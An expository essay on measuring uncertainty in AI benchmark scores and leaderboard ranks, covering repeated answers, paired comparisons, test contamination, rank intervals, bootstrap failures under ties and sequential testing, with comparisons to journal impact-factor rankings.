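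Testers sometimes treat repeated answers to the same item as if they were answers to separate items. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) ran each model four times on 130 problems from recent mathematics competitions and computed intervals as if the 520 answers were independent. It reported 91.25% ± 2.4 points for GPT-5. As an interval for accuracy on new problems of the same kind, this is right only if GPT-5 had the same chance of success on every problem. If GPT-5 always gave the same answer to a given problem, the extra runs would add no information and the margin would be 4.9 points. The correct margin is between 2.4 and 4.9 points.

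As a check, they drew 25 sets of four answers per problem for several models and found that the scores varied little. But every set used the same problems, so the check could detect only inconsistency in a model's answers to those problems. For similar competitions, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) correctly bases its significance tests on problems, because repeated answers "do not create additional independent benchmark items".

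Wang found a related mistake in Terminal-Bench, a test of fewer than 100 command-line tasks. Its published intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks.

Miller advises against lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, as a substitute for repeating questions. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer every time. Suppose the questions in the example with evenly spread chances are true-or-false. At temperature zero, the model is always right on items where its chance of a correct answer was above one half and always wrong on the others. The variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the standard error for 30 items is 9.1 points again, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

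### Comparing two models on the same items

The models on a leaderboard normally answer the same questions, whereas two journals publish different papers. A tester can therefore use a *paired comparison*, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and computes the standard error of the mean difference.

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 100 items once. Both are right on 60 items and both are wrong on 24. Only A is right on 10, and only B is right on 6. A scores 70% and B scores 66%, a gap of 4 points.

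If the tester ignores the pairing, the standard errors of 4.6 points for A and 4.7 for B combine to 6.6 for the gap, and the 95% interval runs from −8.9 to 16.9 points. In the paired comparison, the difference is +1 on ten items, −1 on six and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.40. The standard error of the gap is therefore 4.0 points, and the 95% interval runs from −3.8 to 11.8.

The pairing helps because A and B tend to find the same items hard. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are their scores on item $i$, then

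$$\text{variance of } (a_i - b_i) = \text{variance of } a_i + \text{variance of } b_i - 2\,\text{covariance of } a_i \text{ and } b_i$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Here it is 0.138, which reduces the variance from 0.434 to 0.158.

The interval still includes zero. If the proportions stayed the same, the tester would need about 380 items to exclude zero, or about 1,040 without pairing. If the true gap were 4 points, a new study with 380 items would have only about a 50% chance of excluding zero, because the measured gap would be smaller than 4 points about half the time. An 80% chance would take almost 780 items.

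Miller uses the same kind of calculation to estimate that a tester needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap, but he makes an arithmetic error. He uses a variance of 1/9 for the differences, while his assumed correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12. The corrected figure is about 730 questions.

Combining pairing with repeated answers works better than either alone. Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a Python programming test with 164 problems, and two typical models that solve about half of them:

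| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Smallest significant gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing removes the variation due to item difficulty that both models share, and averaging over repeated answers removes the variation due to each model's inconsistency. For two similar models, little other variation remains. Wang found this pattern on many tests, using results from more than 100,000 pairs of models.

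Wang also offers a shortcut for readers who have only the published scores. With one answer per item, the paired standard error of a gap is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so two models near that level need a gap of about 3.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applied paired tests to 29 pairs of leading systems on that leaderboard and couldn't establish which system was better in any pair.

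Leaderboards rarely show paired errors, partly because each error applies to a pair of models and doesn't fit beside a single model's score. Readers can compute paired errors if the tester releases the result for each item, as SWE-bench does. They couldn't do this for journals even if Clarivate released every citation count, because two journals have no papers in common.

### Rebuilding a test from scratch

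Repeated answers and paired comparisons both use a test's existing items. Some researchers have built a second test with new items by following the procedure used to build the first.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for two sets of labelled photographs. ImageNet tests whether a program can recognise what a photograph shows. For their new version they collected 10,000 photographs from the same website and period, and gave paid annotators the original instructions. Scores fell by 11 to 14 points:

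| Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The ranking changed very little, and the models that changed places at the top were nearly tied. But PNASNet's new score was about ten points below the lower end of its original 95% interval, which ran from 82.5% to 83.2%. Chance in the choice of photographs could explain only about one point of that gap.

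Researchers had been tuning their models on the old photographs for years, which might have inflated the scores. Recht and colleagues doubted this explanation because newer models, which had had more opportunity for such tuning, lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. They concluded that the new photographs were a little harder, even though they had tried to match the difficulty.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, worked out how the matching had failed. Recht and colleagues had measured each photograph's clarity by asking roughly ten annotators whether the label fitted. With so few annotators, a photograph whose label 60% of people would accept sometimes gets eight votes out of ten, so it looks as clear as an ImageNet photograph whose label 80% would accept. The pool of candidates contained many unclear photographs, so unclear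 photographs that scored too high by chance entered the new test more often than clear ones that scored too low.

When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph in both sets to 40 annotators, the acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. So a careful team using the original instructions had made the new set hard enough to lower scores by about eight points. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it assumes new items come from exactly the same population as the old ones.

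Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems for testing language models, modelled on the popular school mathematics test GSM8k. Some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised it.

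To check the difficulty, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on the old test and 4.36 on the new one. With so few people, that check could easily miss a 10% difference in either direction. The results for the leading models are better evidence, because a harder test would probably have lowered their scores too.

### Yearly, refreshed and templated benchmarks

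Rebuilding a test once shows whether its scores were inflated at that time. Some newer benchmarks add items on a regular schedule instead.

Mathematics competitions publish new problems every year. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, using human results to adjust for any change in difficulty. If contestants at a given percentile did better in 2024, the researchers expected models to do better by a similar amount. Many models beat this expectation on AIME 2024, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-32B-Preview beat it by about 40. The researchers concluded that the 2024 problems had leaked into training data.

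A gap of 10 points is weak evidence for any one model. If a model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it answers each problem four times, the difference between its scores on two 30-problem exams has a standard error of about 9 points. Finding the same gap in many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all took the same two exams, and the 2024 problems may have suited AI models better. QwQ's gap is too large for that to explain it. The gaps were also much smaller on HMMT, a less famous competition whose problems are less likely to appear in training data.

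*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same platform has since added the 2026 editions of both competitions. LiveBench, which covers mathematics, coding and other subjects, changes faster. It replaces about one-sixth of its questions each month, according to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026).

Coding tests have refreshed versions too. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes SWE-bench-Live, whose developers prepare tasks automatically so that they can keep adding recent ones. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which collects new tasks by date, found that DeepSeek's models led the open-source models on both its own tasks and SWE-bench Verified.

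Testers can also alter existing items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared two coding agents on 89 tasks and on versions of those tasks with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the original tasks and 68.0% on the changed ones, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% and 62.5%. Kimi stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 5.5. The changes may have made some tasks harder, so memorisation may not explain all of the drop.

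A template makes such changes automatically. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) varies the constants, variables and wording of problems from a university mathematics competition. *VAR-MATH* (2025) replaces the numbers in competition problems with symbols and generates several versions of each problem. Scores on these versions varied less than scores on the originals, especially for AIME 2025.

That extra stability is similar to what repeated answers provide. A model that doesn't know how to solve a problem will probably fail every version of it, so 30 templates with five versions each provide far less information than 150 independent items. Templates make memorised answers less useful, but they are a poor substitute for new problems.

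### Cost, leakage and difficulty

Good new items are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam had a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. Even school mathematics problems need a lot of checking. Zhang and colleagues started GSM1k with 2,108 draft problems and kept 1,205. They discarded most of the others because a second person, working independently, got a different answer.

Competition problems cost testers almost nothing, but there are few of them. The four main short-answer competitions that Balunovic and colleagues used in 2025 had 130 problems in total. At that rate, collecting the 380 items needed to separate models A and B would take nearly three years.

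*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that new test sets are often useful only briefly, because they soon end up in developers' training data. Some new items also resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found problems similar to 8 of the 30 in AIME 2025 already online. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites an OpenAI investigation of SWE-bench Verified in which every leading model tested could reproduce the official solution or exact wording of some tasks.

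*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* measured leakage in four *base models*, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few test questions and let it keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval's problems with their official solutions and copied a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 35% of GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions.

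They then recalculated the scores with no credit for leaked items. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last of the four models. This correction is severe, because a model may be able to solve a leaked problem without relying on memory. ERNIE would still rank first if it could have earned about 70% of the lost points without the leak, which researchers can test only with new items.

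Exams also vary in difficulty from year to year. Educational testers adjust for this by linking two versions of an exam through questions that appear in both or people who take both, as *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains. For AI, the same models can take both versions. Suppose a group of older models averages 60% on last year's exam and 54% on this year's. A tester might decide that this year's exam is six points harder and raise a new model's score on it from 70% to 76%. But if the older models had seen last year's exam in training, some of those six points reflect leakage, and 76% is too high. Human contestants are a safer link because they haven't memorised the old exam, though one year's contestants may be stronger than another's.

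Refreshing a test can also remove the advantage of shared items. If LiveBench replaces a sixth of its questions each month and doesn't retest its models, two models tested a month apart share five-sixths of their questions. Two models tested six months apart share none, so their scores are no easier to compare than two journals' JIFs.

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of programming in obscure languages, has a plan to avoid this. Every six months from November 2026, its developers intend to add at least 40 private problems and rerun every listed model on the old and new problems together. They won't publish results for individual private problems, in case model developers use them for tuning. Outsiders therefore won't be able to compute a paired error, so the benchmark's developers would have to publish it.

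### Withheld test data

Test items can stay useful for longer if the tester keeps them secret. GSM1k's developers didn't publish it at first, but they had to send the problems to AI companies to test the companies' models. They held back a few more problems in case the others leaked. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement. AI developers would submit finished models before anyone outside the organising team saw the tasks, and the organisers would run every model in the same way.

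NIST's programme of hidden-data tests, which began in July 2026, has some of these features. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer their models for testing in a closed environment. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page lists three initial image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. At launch, the programme had results for one model. According to its road map, NIST (2026) hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, and its leaderboard will show measures of uncertainty alongside scores.

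Keeping test items secret makes it less likely that a model has seen them, but a hidden test with 100 items has the same sampling error as a public one of the same size. NIST's *FAQs* caution readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, but add that some generalisation might become possible once the programme has many datasets.

### How often leaderboards use new items

Of the three kinds of resampling, new items provide the strongest reason to treat benchmarks differently from journals. A model can also answer the same question repeatedly, which journals have no equivalent for, but repeated answers can't show how it would do on other questions. A journal publishes new papers each year, but nobody can order another thousand from the same editors for the same period, and by the following year the editors, authors and topics may have changed. A tester who keeps a copy of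 a model can give the same model new items years later.

Leaderboards make much less use of new items than of repeated answers. Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and MathArena all give models several attempts at the same items on at least some tests. MathArena, LiveBench and SWE-rebench regularly add new items, but GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified, two of the most widely quoted tests, have fixed sets of questions. Their published scores are no more certain just because new questions could be written.

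Even the benchmarks that add items do so mainly to test models on items that were not in their training data. To measure how much scores depend on the choice of items, a tester could collect twice as many items as needed, divide them at random and keep half hidden. The two halves would differ in difficulty only by chance, which would avoid the problem that affected the second ImageNet. Recht and colleagues described this design in 2019, but knew of no such hidden half for either of the tests they rebuilt.

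## From uncertain scores to uncertain ranks

People mostly use a leaderboard for its order, so they need to know how much chance could have changed the ranks as well as the scores. Statisticians studied this problem in league tables that rank schools by exam results or hospitals by death rates. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter described the limitations of such tables in 1996. In 2005, the Royal Statistical Society advised against league tables that don't show how uncertain their ranks are, and recommended considerable caution even with those that do.

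A rank is a count of the competitors with higher scores:

$$\text{rank of } j = 1 + \text{number of competitors whose true score is higher than } j\text{'s}$$

A hospital's rank depends on every hospital's score, and a small error can change it a lot if the scores are close together. Suppose 20 hospitals have true survival rates that rise in equal steps from 90.0% to 91.9%, and each published rate has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Each rate is accurate to about a point, which is good enough for most purposes, but 0.5 points is the difference between hospitals five places apart in the table. If the steps were two points instead of 0.1, the same errors would rarely change the order of two neighbouring hospitals.

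### Journals at the ends and in the middle

Greenwood's 2007 study of journals in experimental medicine was mainly about ranks. Its Poisson model gives each journal its own underlying citation rate and assumes that the logarithms of these rates follow a bell curve. Greenwood drew tens of thousands of sets of plausible rates and ranked the journals in each set. The middle 95% of a journal's ranks formed its *rank interval*, the range of ranks that are plausible given the data.

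The rank intervals were 7 places wide on average and 15 at the widest. The top three journals had narrow intervals, and the interval for the top journal contained only first place. For journals in probability and statistics, Greenwood estimated that a rank could easily vary by 20 or 30 places, a quarter to a third of the table.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the model leaves out the differences between a journal's articles. Greenwood also advised against cutoffs, because journals just above and just below a cutoff may have almost the same underlying citation rate. Clarivate's quartile boundaries are cutoffs of this kind.

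Stern (2013), in *Uncertainty measures for economics journal impact factors*, used article-level citations to compute a standard error for every economics journal with a five-year impact factor. Two journals were clearly ahead of the rest, and both a leading group of 9 to 11 journals and the bottom four were fairly distinct. The other journals' intervals overlapped, so their ranks were quite uncertain. Stern's blog post of the same name (2013) gives the total as 230 journals and adds that the small yearly changes in rank that journals publicise have little meaning. Even the order of the top two depended on the type of average. The *Journal of Economic Literature* had the higher mean, but its median article had three citations, half as many as the median article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

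König and colleagues later used their bootstrap of recursive impact factors to find rank intervals for 319 economics journals. They re-ranked the journals in each redraw and took the middle 95% of each journal's ranks. They also used a stricter method from *Statistical Uncertainty in the Ranking of Journals and Universities* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2022). This method compares the journals in pairs and counts only clear differences. The table shows five journals.

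| Journal | Rank | Recursive impact factor | Standard error | Bootstrap rank interval | Pairwise rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Quarterly Journal of Economics* | 1 | 0.570 | 0.031 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| *American Economic Review* | 5 | 0.230 | 0.012 | 3 to 6 | 2 to 7 |
| *Games and Economic Behavior* | 38 | 0.0374 | 0.0038 | 36 to 51 | 25 to 74 |
| *Economic Development and Cultural Change* | 39 | 0.0374 | 0.0125 | 27 to 75 | 20 to 319 |
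| *Macroeconomic Dynamics* | 117 | 0.0092 | 0.0013 | 98 to 143 | 44 to 210 |

The journals in 38th and 39th place have almost identical impact factors, but the 39th has more than three times the standard error. By the pairwise method, it could rank anywhere from 20th to last. A published ranking would not show that its position is much less certain than that of the 38th.

Ranks in the middle of the table are uncertain mainly because many journals there have similar scores. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* would still be first if its score fell by nine standard errors and the other scores stayed the same. *Macroeconomic Dynamics* would rise to 111th if its score were one standard error higher and drop to 130th if it were one standard error lower. Intervals at the two ends are also narrow because a journal in first place can't rise and one in last place can't fall, so only errors in one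 direction can change their ranks. In the bootstrap, the *Korean Economic Review* never ranked higher than 316th out of 319.

The two methods agree on first place but disagree on much of the rest of the ranking. The average rank interval was 53.4 places wide with the bootstrap and 193.3 with the pairwise method. To judge which is closer to the truth, we need to look at how a ranking can go wrong when competitors are tied or nearly tied.

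### Why overlapping score intervals are a poor test

Calling two competitors tied because their confidence intervals overlap is a common shortcut that often misses real differences. If two independent scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are $2 \times 1.96 = 3.92$ standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is only $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as each score's, so a 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.77$ standard errors.

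For two models that score around 80% on a test with 1,000 items, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The required gap depends heavily on the test:

| Test of the difference | Gap needed (points) |
|---|---|
| The two 95% intervals don't overlap | 5.0 |
| The interval for the difference excludes zero, treating the scores as independent | 3.5 |
| The same, with a typical paired comparison | 2.5 |

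The last row uses Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a gap is close to the ordinary standard error of one score. By this rule, a four-point gap would be fairly clear evidence of a difference, even though the two scores' intervals would overlap on a chart.

Goldstein and Healy showed in 1995 how to draw intervals that readers can compare by eye. For two independent scores with equal standard errors, each bar should extend about 1.39 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. These bars work for comparing one pair, but they are too short to be 95% intervals for the individual scores.

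A ranking involves many pairs, which creates the opposite problem. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so if all 15 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about five false differences on average. Stern's 2013 rank ranges did not account for this, and Stern called them "a bit naive" for that reason in a blog post about the paper by König and colleagues.

### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

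A rank interval for a model can be built by testing it against every other model and counting the clear results. With $M$ models, the ends of the interval for model A are

$$\text{best possible rank} = 1 + \text{number of models shown to be better than A}$$

$$\text{worst possible rank} = M - \text{number of models shown to be worse than A}$$

Suppose there are five models, A to E, and the tests show that A is better than D and E but not whether it is better or worse than B or C. Only B and C could rank above A, so A's rank is between 1 and 3.

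To allow for the number of tests, statisticians often use a method that Sture Holm published in 1979. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With $K$ tests and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the smallest p-value has to be at most $\alpha/K$, the next at most $\alpha/(K-1)$, and so on. The tester stops at the first one that fails. For a 95% rank interval, half of the 5% goes to tests of whether A is better than the others and half to tests of whether it is worse. The first set of tests might look like this:

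| Is A better than | p-value | Must be at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| E? | 0.0001 | 0.025/4 = 0.0063 | Yes |
| D? | 0.004 | 0.025/3 = 0.0083 | Yes |
| C? | 0.02 | 0.025/2 = 0.0125 | Not shown, so stop |
| B? | 0.3 | – | Not shown |

Without the correction, the result against C would also have been significant, and A's rank interval would have been 1 to 2. The interval can be wrong only if at least one of the tests finds a false difference, and Holm's method limits the chance of that to 5% over both sets. The method works however strongly the tests depend on each other, which matters on a leaderboard because every model answers the same items.

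The 5% applies to a model that the reader chose before seeing the results. But news reports usually pick the model that came first, which is more likely than the others to have been lucky. To account for this selection, the intervals for all the models must be right at once. Statisticians call these *simultaneous* intervals, and the ordinary kind *marginal*. For five models, the simultaneous version treats all 20 one-sided tests as a single set, so the smallest p-value has to be at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025. The result against D, at 0.004, would then pass only if several other pairs were also clearly different. If it failed, A's interval would widen to 1 to 4.

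In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) computed marginal intervals for 45 chatbots on Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first, with an interval containing only first place. The next seven models were clearly behind it and ahead of the ninth, but their order was mostly unsettled, and most of their intervals ran from 2 to 7 or 2 to 8. Grok 3 Mini High, in 24th place, had an interval of 17 to 29.

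The pattern for chatbots looks like the one for journals, though most of the intervals cover a much smaller share of the table. Arena already publishes a "rank spread" for each model. The new interval matched that spread for about half of the chatbots and was wider for the others, usually by a few places at most. A leaderboard can therefore print rank intervals without making its table unreadable.

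### Why the bootstrap fails under ties

The bootstrap seems to be an easier way to build a rank interval, because the analyst only has to redraw the data, rank everyone again and see how much the ranks vary. It works well if the true scores are far apart, but if some are tied, the intervals are too narrow.

If ten models are equally good, one of them will still come first on the test by luck. Every bootstrap sample is redrawn from the same test results, so this model will usually rank near the top again and almost never last. Its bootstrap interval might run from 1 to 7, although it is no better than the model in tenth place. A larger test doesn't solve the problem, because it shrinks the accidental gaps between the models but also makes the redrawn scores vary less, so the accidental order looks just as stable.

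Neuhof and Benjamini measured this with simulated results for 10 or 30 models, with either 10 or 200 scores for each. They set the intervals' stated coverage at 90%, 95% or 98%. Averaged over these settings, the actual coverage was:

| Method | No ties | Some models tied |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's method | 99.9% | 98.4% |

With 30 models and a stated coverage of 95%, the bootstrap's coverage under ties was about 57% on average, whether each model had 10 scores or 200. Part of the shortfall arises because an interval counts as correct only if it contains every place that the tied models share. If three models tie for second, for example, each model's interval must contain places 2, 3 and 4. The bootstrap would do better if containing one of those places were enough. But the stricter definition suits a reader who wants to know which models the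 data can separate, because an interval of 2 to 3 would wrongly imply that the model is ahead of at least one of the others.

Holm's method, by contrast, has 99.9% coverage, which is higher than required, so its intervals are wider than necessary. In simulations with 30 models, only 10 scores per model and no ties, its intervals were often more than twice as wide as the bootstrap's.

The same problem explains much of the disagreement about economics journals. Exact ties are unlikely among 319 journals, but many of their scores are very close, and near-ties cause similar trouble. König and colleagues therefore also tried a correction by Xie and others, which changes how a rank is counted. Normally, a competitor adds 1 to a journal's rank if it is ahead, even by a tiny margin, and 0 if it is behind. The corrected rank is

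$$1 + \sum_{k \ne j} G\left(\frac{\theta_k - \theta_j}{b}\right)$$

where $\theta_k$ and $\theta_j$ are the scores of the two journals and $G$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A competitor that is far ahead still adds 1, but one that is level adds 0.5, so tiny changes in score no longer move a journal by a whole place. The correction also widens the interval to allow for near-ties. On average, the corrected intervals were 97.6 places wide.

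The result depends on $b$, which determines how close two scores must be to count as nearly tied. When König and colleagues set $b$ to the standard error of the difference, as the pairwise method does, the average width rose to 182.8, close to the pairwise method's 193.3. This setting therefore explains most of the gap between the two methods. The simple bootstrap's intervals are too narrow, while the pairwise method guarantees its stated coverage but may produce intervals that are too wide. The right width is probably between 53 and 193 places. Even 53 places is a sixth of the table, so most of the small differences in rank between these journals mean very little.

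The bootstrap also gave strange results for five transport journals, whose published ranks were better than the best rank in their intervals. The *Journal of Transport Geography*, for example, was 119th, with an interval of 121 to 160. König and colleagues suspect one article was responsible. It had 31 citations, 29 of them from these five journals, and a redraw leaves out any given article about 37% of the time.

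### What counts as one observation

A correct method can still give a misleading rank interval if the tester treats the wrong thing as an independent observation. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, a second paper by Neuhof and Benjamini, shows this with 15 models on MMLU. They used 100 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt, which gave 570,000 answers per model.

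They tested the same average differences between models in three ways:

| Unit of observation | Number of units | Rank intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 570,000 | Every model has a single rank |
| Each prompt wording, averaged over all questions | 100 | Similar to those for each answer |
| Each subject, averaged over questions and wordings | 57 | Several overlap |

With subjects as the unit, any of three models could rank fourth. The scores were the same, and only the estimate of how much they might have varied had changed.

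A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. If two models differ in correctness on a fifth of the 570,000 answers, and each is right on about half of those, treating every answer as independent gives the gap between the models a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. But if the gap varies from subject to subject with a standard deviation of 5 points, its standard error over 57 subjects is $5/\sqrt{57}$, or about 0.66 points, 11 times as large. A lead of half a point could then easily be due to chance, even though it would look certain if every answer were treated as independent.

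The intervals are wider because the models' relative performance varied more between subjects than between wordings, not simply because there were only 57 subjects. When Neuhof and Benjamini used 57 randomly chosen wordings instead of 100, the ranks stayed about as clear as before. Across subjects, the results differed more. In clinical knowledge, for example, the models fell into several distinct groups, but in virology almost all of them were equivalent. In 27 of the 57 subjects, the data ruled out at most one of the 15 models from the top three.

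Treating every answer as a unit is defensible only for claims about this exact set of questions and wordings. Someone who wants to know which model has the best general knowledge needs the intervals based on subjects, even though MMLU's subjects aren't a random sample.

With enough answers, a test can also establish differences that are too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the analysis with an *indifference margin*, counting one model as better only if they could establish a lead of more than 2 percentage points. The rank intervals then overlapped for all three units. This version is more useful to a buyer who wouldn't pay more for a one-point advantage, since a firm second place matters little if the model in fifth place is almost as good.

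### Checking a ranking as results arrive

All these intervals assume that the tester chooses the number of items in advance and looks at the results once. But testers often watch the results come in and stop when the order seems clear. Each look is another chance to find a false difference, so stopping at a clear result makes the published result more likely to be false. Medical statisticians have known about this problem since at least the 1960s, because doctors want to check a trial's results before it ends.

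In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models on a 2,000-item test. They built simultaneous rank intervals with Holm's method at the 5% level and checked them 200 times in each run as the answers came in. In 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the pairwise test, at least one check falsely ranked one model above another. With a single check planned in advance, this happened in only 3% to 4% of runs, which is within the 5% level, so the excess errors came from checking repeatedly.

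Six equal models are the hardest case, because any claimed difference must be false. When the models' true scores were 0.4 percentage points apart, false statements appeared in only 4.6% to 11.7% of runs. False statements are therefore most likely when models are tied or almost tied, which is also when a tester is most likely to keep checking.

Khosravi and Huo's remedy measures evidence by the winnings of an imaginary gambler. To test whether model A is better than model B, the gambler starts with $1 and bets a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of their money on A before each item. The money grows by that fraction if only A gets the item right, shrinks by it if only B does, and stays the same otherwise. After $a$ items that only A got right and $b$ items that only B got right, the gambler has

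$$(1+\lambda)^a (1-\lambda)^b$$

If A is no better than B, the gambler can't expect to make money on these bets. A 1939 theorem by Jean Ville shows that the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. Because this limit applies however long the betting goes on, the tester can check the results after every item and stop at any time, and the total chance of a false result is still at most 5%.

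In the earlier example of a 100-item test, A alone was right on ten items and B alone on six. A gambler who bet a quarter of their money each time would finish with $1.25^{10} \times 0.75^6$, or about $1.66, far below $20. If A alone had been right on 14 items and B alone on none, the gambler would have had about $22.70. The best fraction to bet depends on the unknown gap between the models, so Khosravi and Huo average the results of five gamblers who bet between 3% and 50% of their money.

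To rank more than two models, the method starts with every possible order, including ties. Three models, A, B and C, have 13 possible orders. In one of them, A and B tie and C ranks below both. If that order is true, bets on A over B, B over A, C over A and C over B should all fail to make money. The method discards the order if the gamblers on these four bets ever have an average of $20 or more. It reports that one model is better than another only if it ranks higher in every remaining order. Eight models have 545,835 possible orders, so larger leaderboards need faster versions of the method.

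In the simulation with six equal models and 200 checks, this method made a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

### Tiers instead of ranks

Khosravi and Huo also sort models into *tiers*. A model is in tier 1 if the method hasn't shown any other model to be better. It is in tier 2 if the method has shown at least one model to be better, and in tier 3 if the method has also shown another model to be better than that one. For example, if the method shows that A is better than D and D is better than E, then E is in tier 3. A model in tier 3 therefore has a true rank of third or worse.

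Suppose the only established results among five models are that A is better than D, A is better than E, and D is better than E. Then A, B and C are all in tier 1, D is in tier 2 and E is in tier 3. Their rank intervals show more:

| Model | Tier | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| D | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| E | 3 | 3 to 5 |

B and C are in the top tier only because the tests established nothing about them. Either could be the worst of the five. Tiers are easier to read than intervals, but a leaderboard that prints "tier 1" without explaining this could lead readers to treat B and C as proven leaders. Printing both the tiers and the intervals would be safer.

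Khosravi and Huo applied the method to stored results for 395 language models on six benchmarks, adding the items in random order. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, half of the differences in the final MMLU ranking were established after half of the questions, and the models formed three tiers on average. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, almost none were established by then. When the 20 models were instead spread across the whole MMLU leaderboard, 91% of the differences were established by the halfway point.

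Scores can therefore be closest together at the top of a benchmark, whereas those of the top economics journals are far apart. Similarly, paired tests on SWE-bench Verified couldn't separate any of 29 pairs of leading coding systems. Arena has a clear leader, so this isn't true of every leaderboard. Still, first place isn't necessarily the most reliable rank on an AI leaderboard, though it often is in a ranking of journals.

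Checking the results before a test is finished can also save money, because a tester can stop testing a model once the question about it is settled. Finding which of the 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took only 6.2% of the answers that a full test would have needed, because most of the models were so far behind that their tests could end early.

These results concern the models' order by accuracy on the benchmark itself, not their order on new questions. As the test nears its end, few items remain that could change the order. By the last item, more than 80% of the differences among the top 20 were established on every benchmark. The method also works for generalized accuracy, but the evidence builds more slowly near the end of the test.

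The method also needs a fixed list of models, but most public leaderboards add new ones every few weeks. A tester could start a new analysis for each longer list and divide the 5% among the analyses, for example with 2.5% for the first list, 1.25% for the second and so on. The combined chance of a false statement would stay below 5%, but the gamblers would need $40 to establish a result on the first list and $80 on the second, so each new list would require stronger evidence than the last.

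## Composite indices and errors that no interval includes

A rank interval for one benchmark does not account for the choice of benchmark. Headlines about the best AI model often quote a composite index, which also depends on which benchmarks the publisher includes, how it scales their scores and how much weight it gives each one. These choices can reverse the order of two models even when every score is exact.

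### How a composite index is built

Artificial Analysis computes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations. If evaluation $b$ has weight $w_b$ and its score has standard error $\text{SE}_b$, the standard error of the index is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{index}} = \sqrt{\sum_b w_b^2\,\text{SE}_b^2}$$

If we treat the items as independent, we can use the published item counts to calculate an upper limit on each evaluation's contribution to the index's sampling error, because the standard deviation of item scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5.

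| Evaluation | Weight | Items | Largest contribution, $w_b\,\text{SE}_b$ (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 0.90 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 0.79 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 0.62 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 0.25 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 0.16 |
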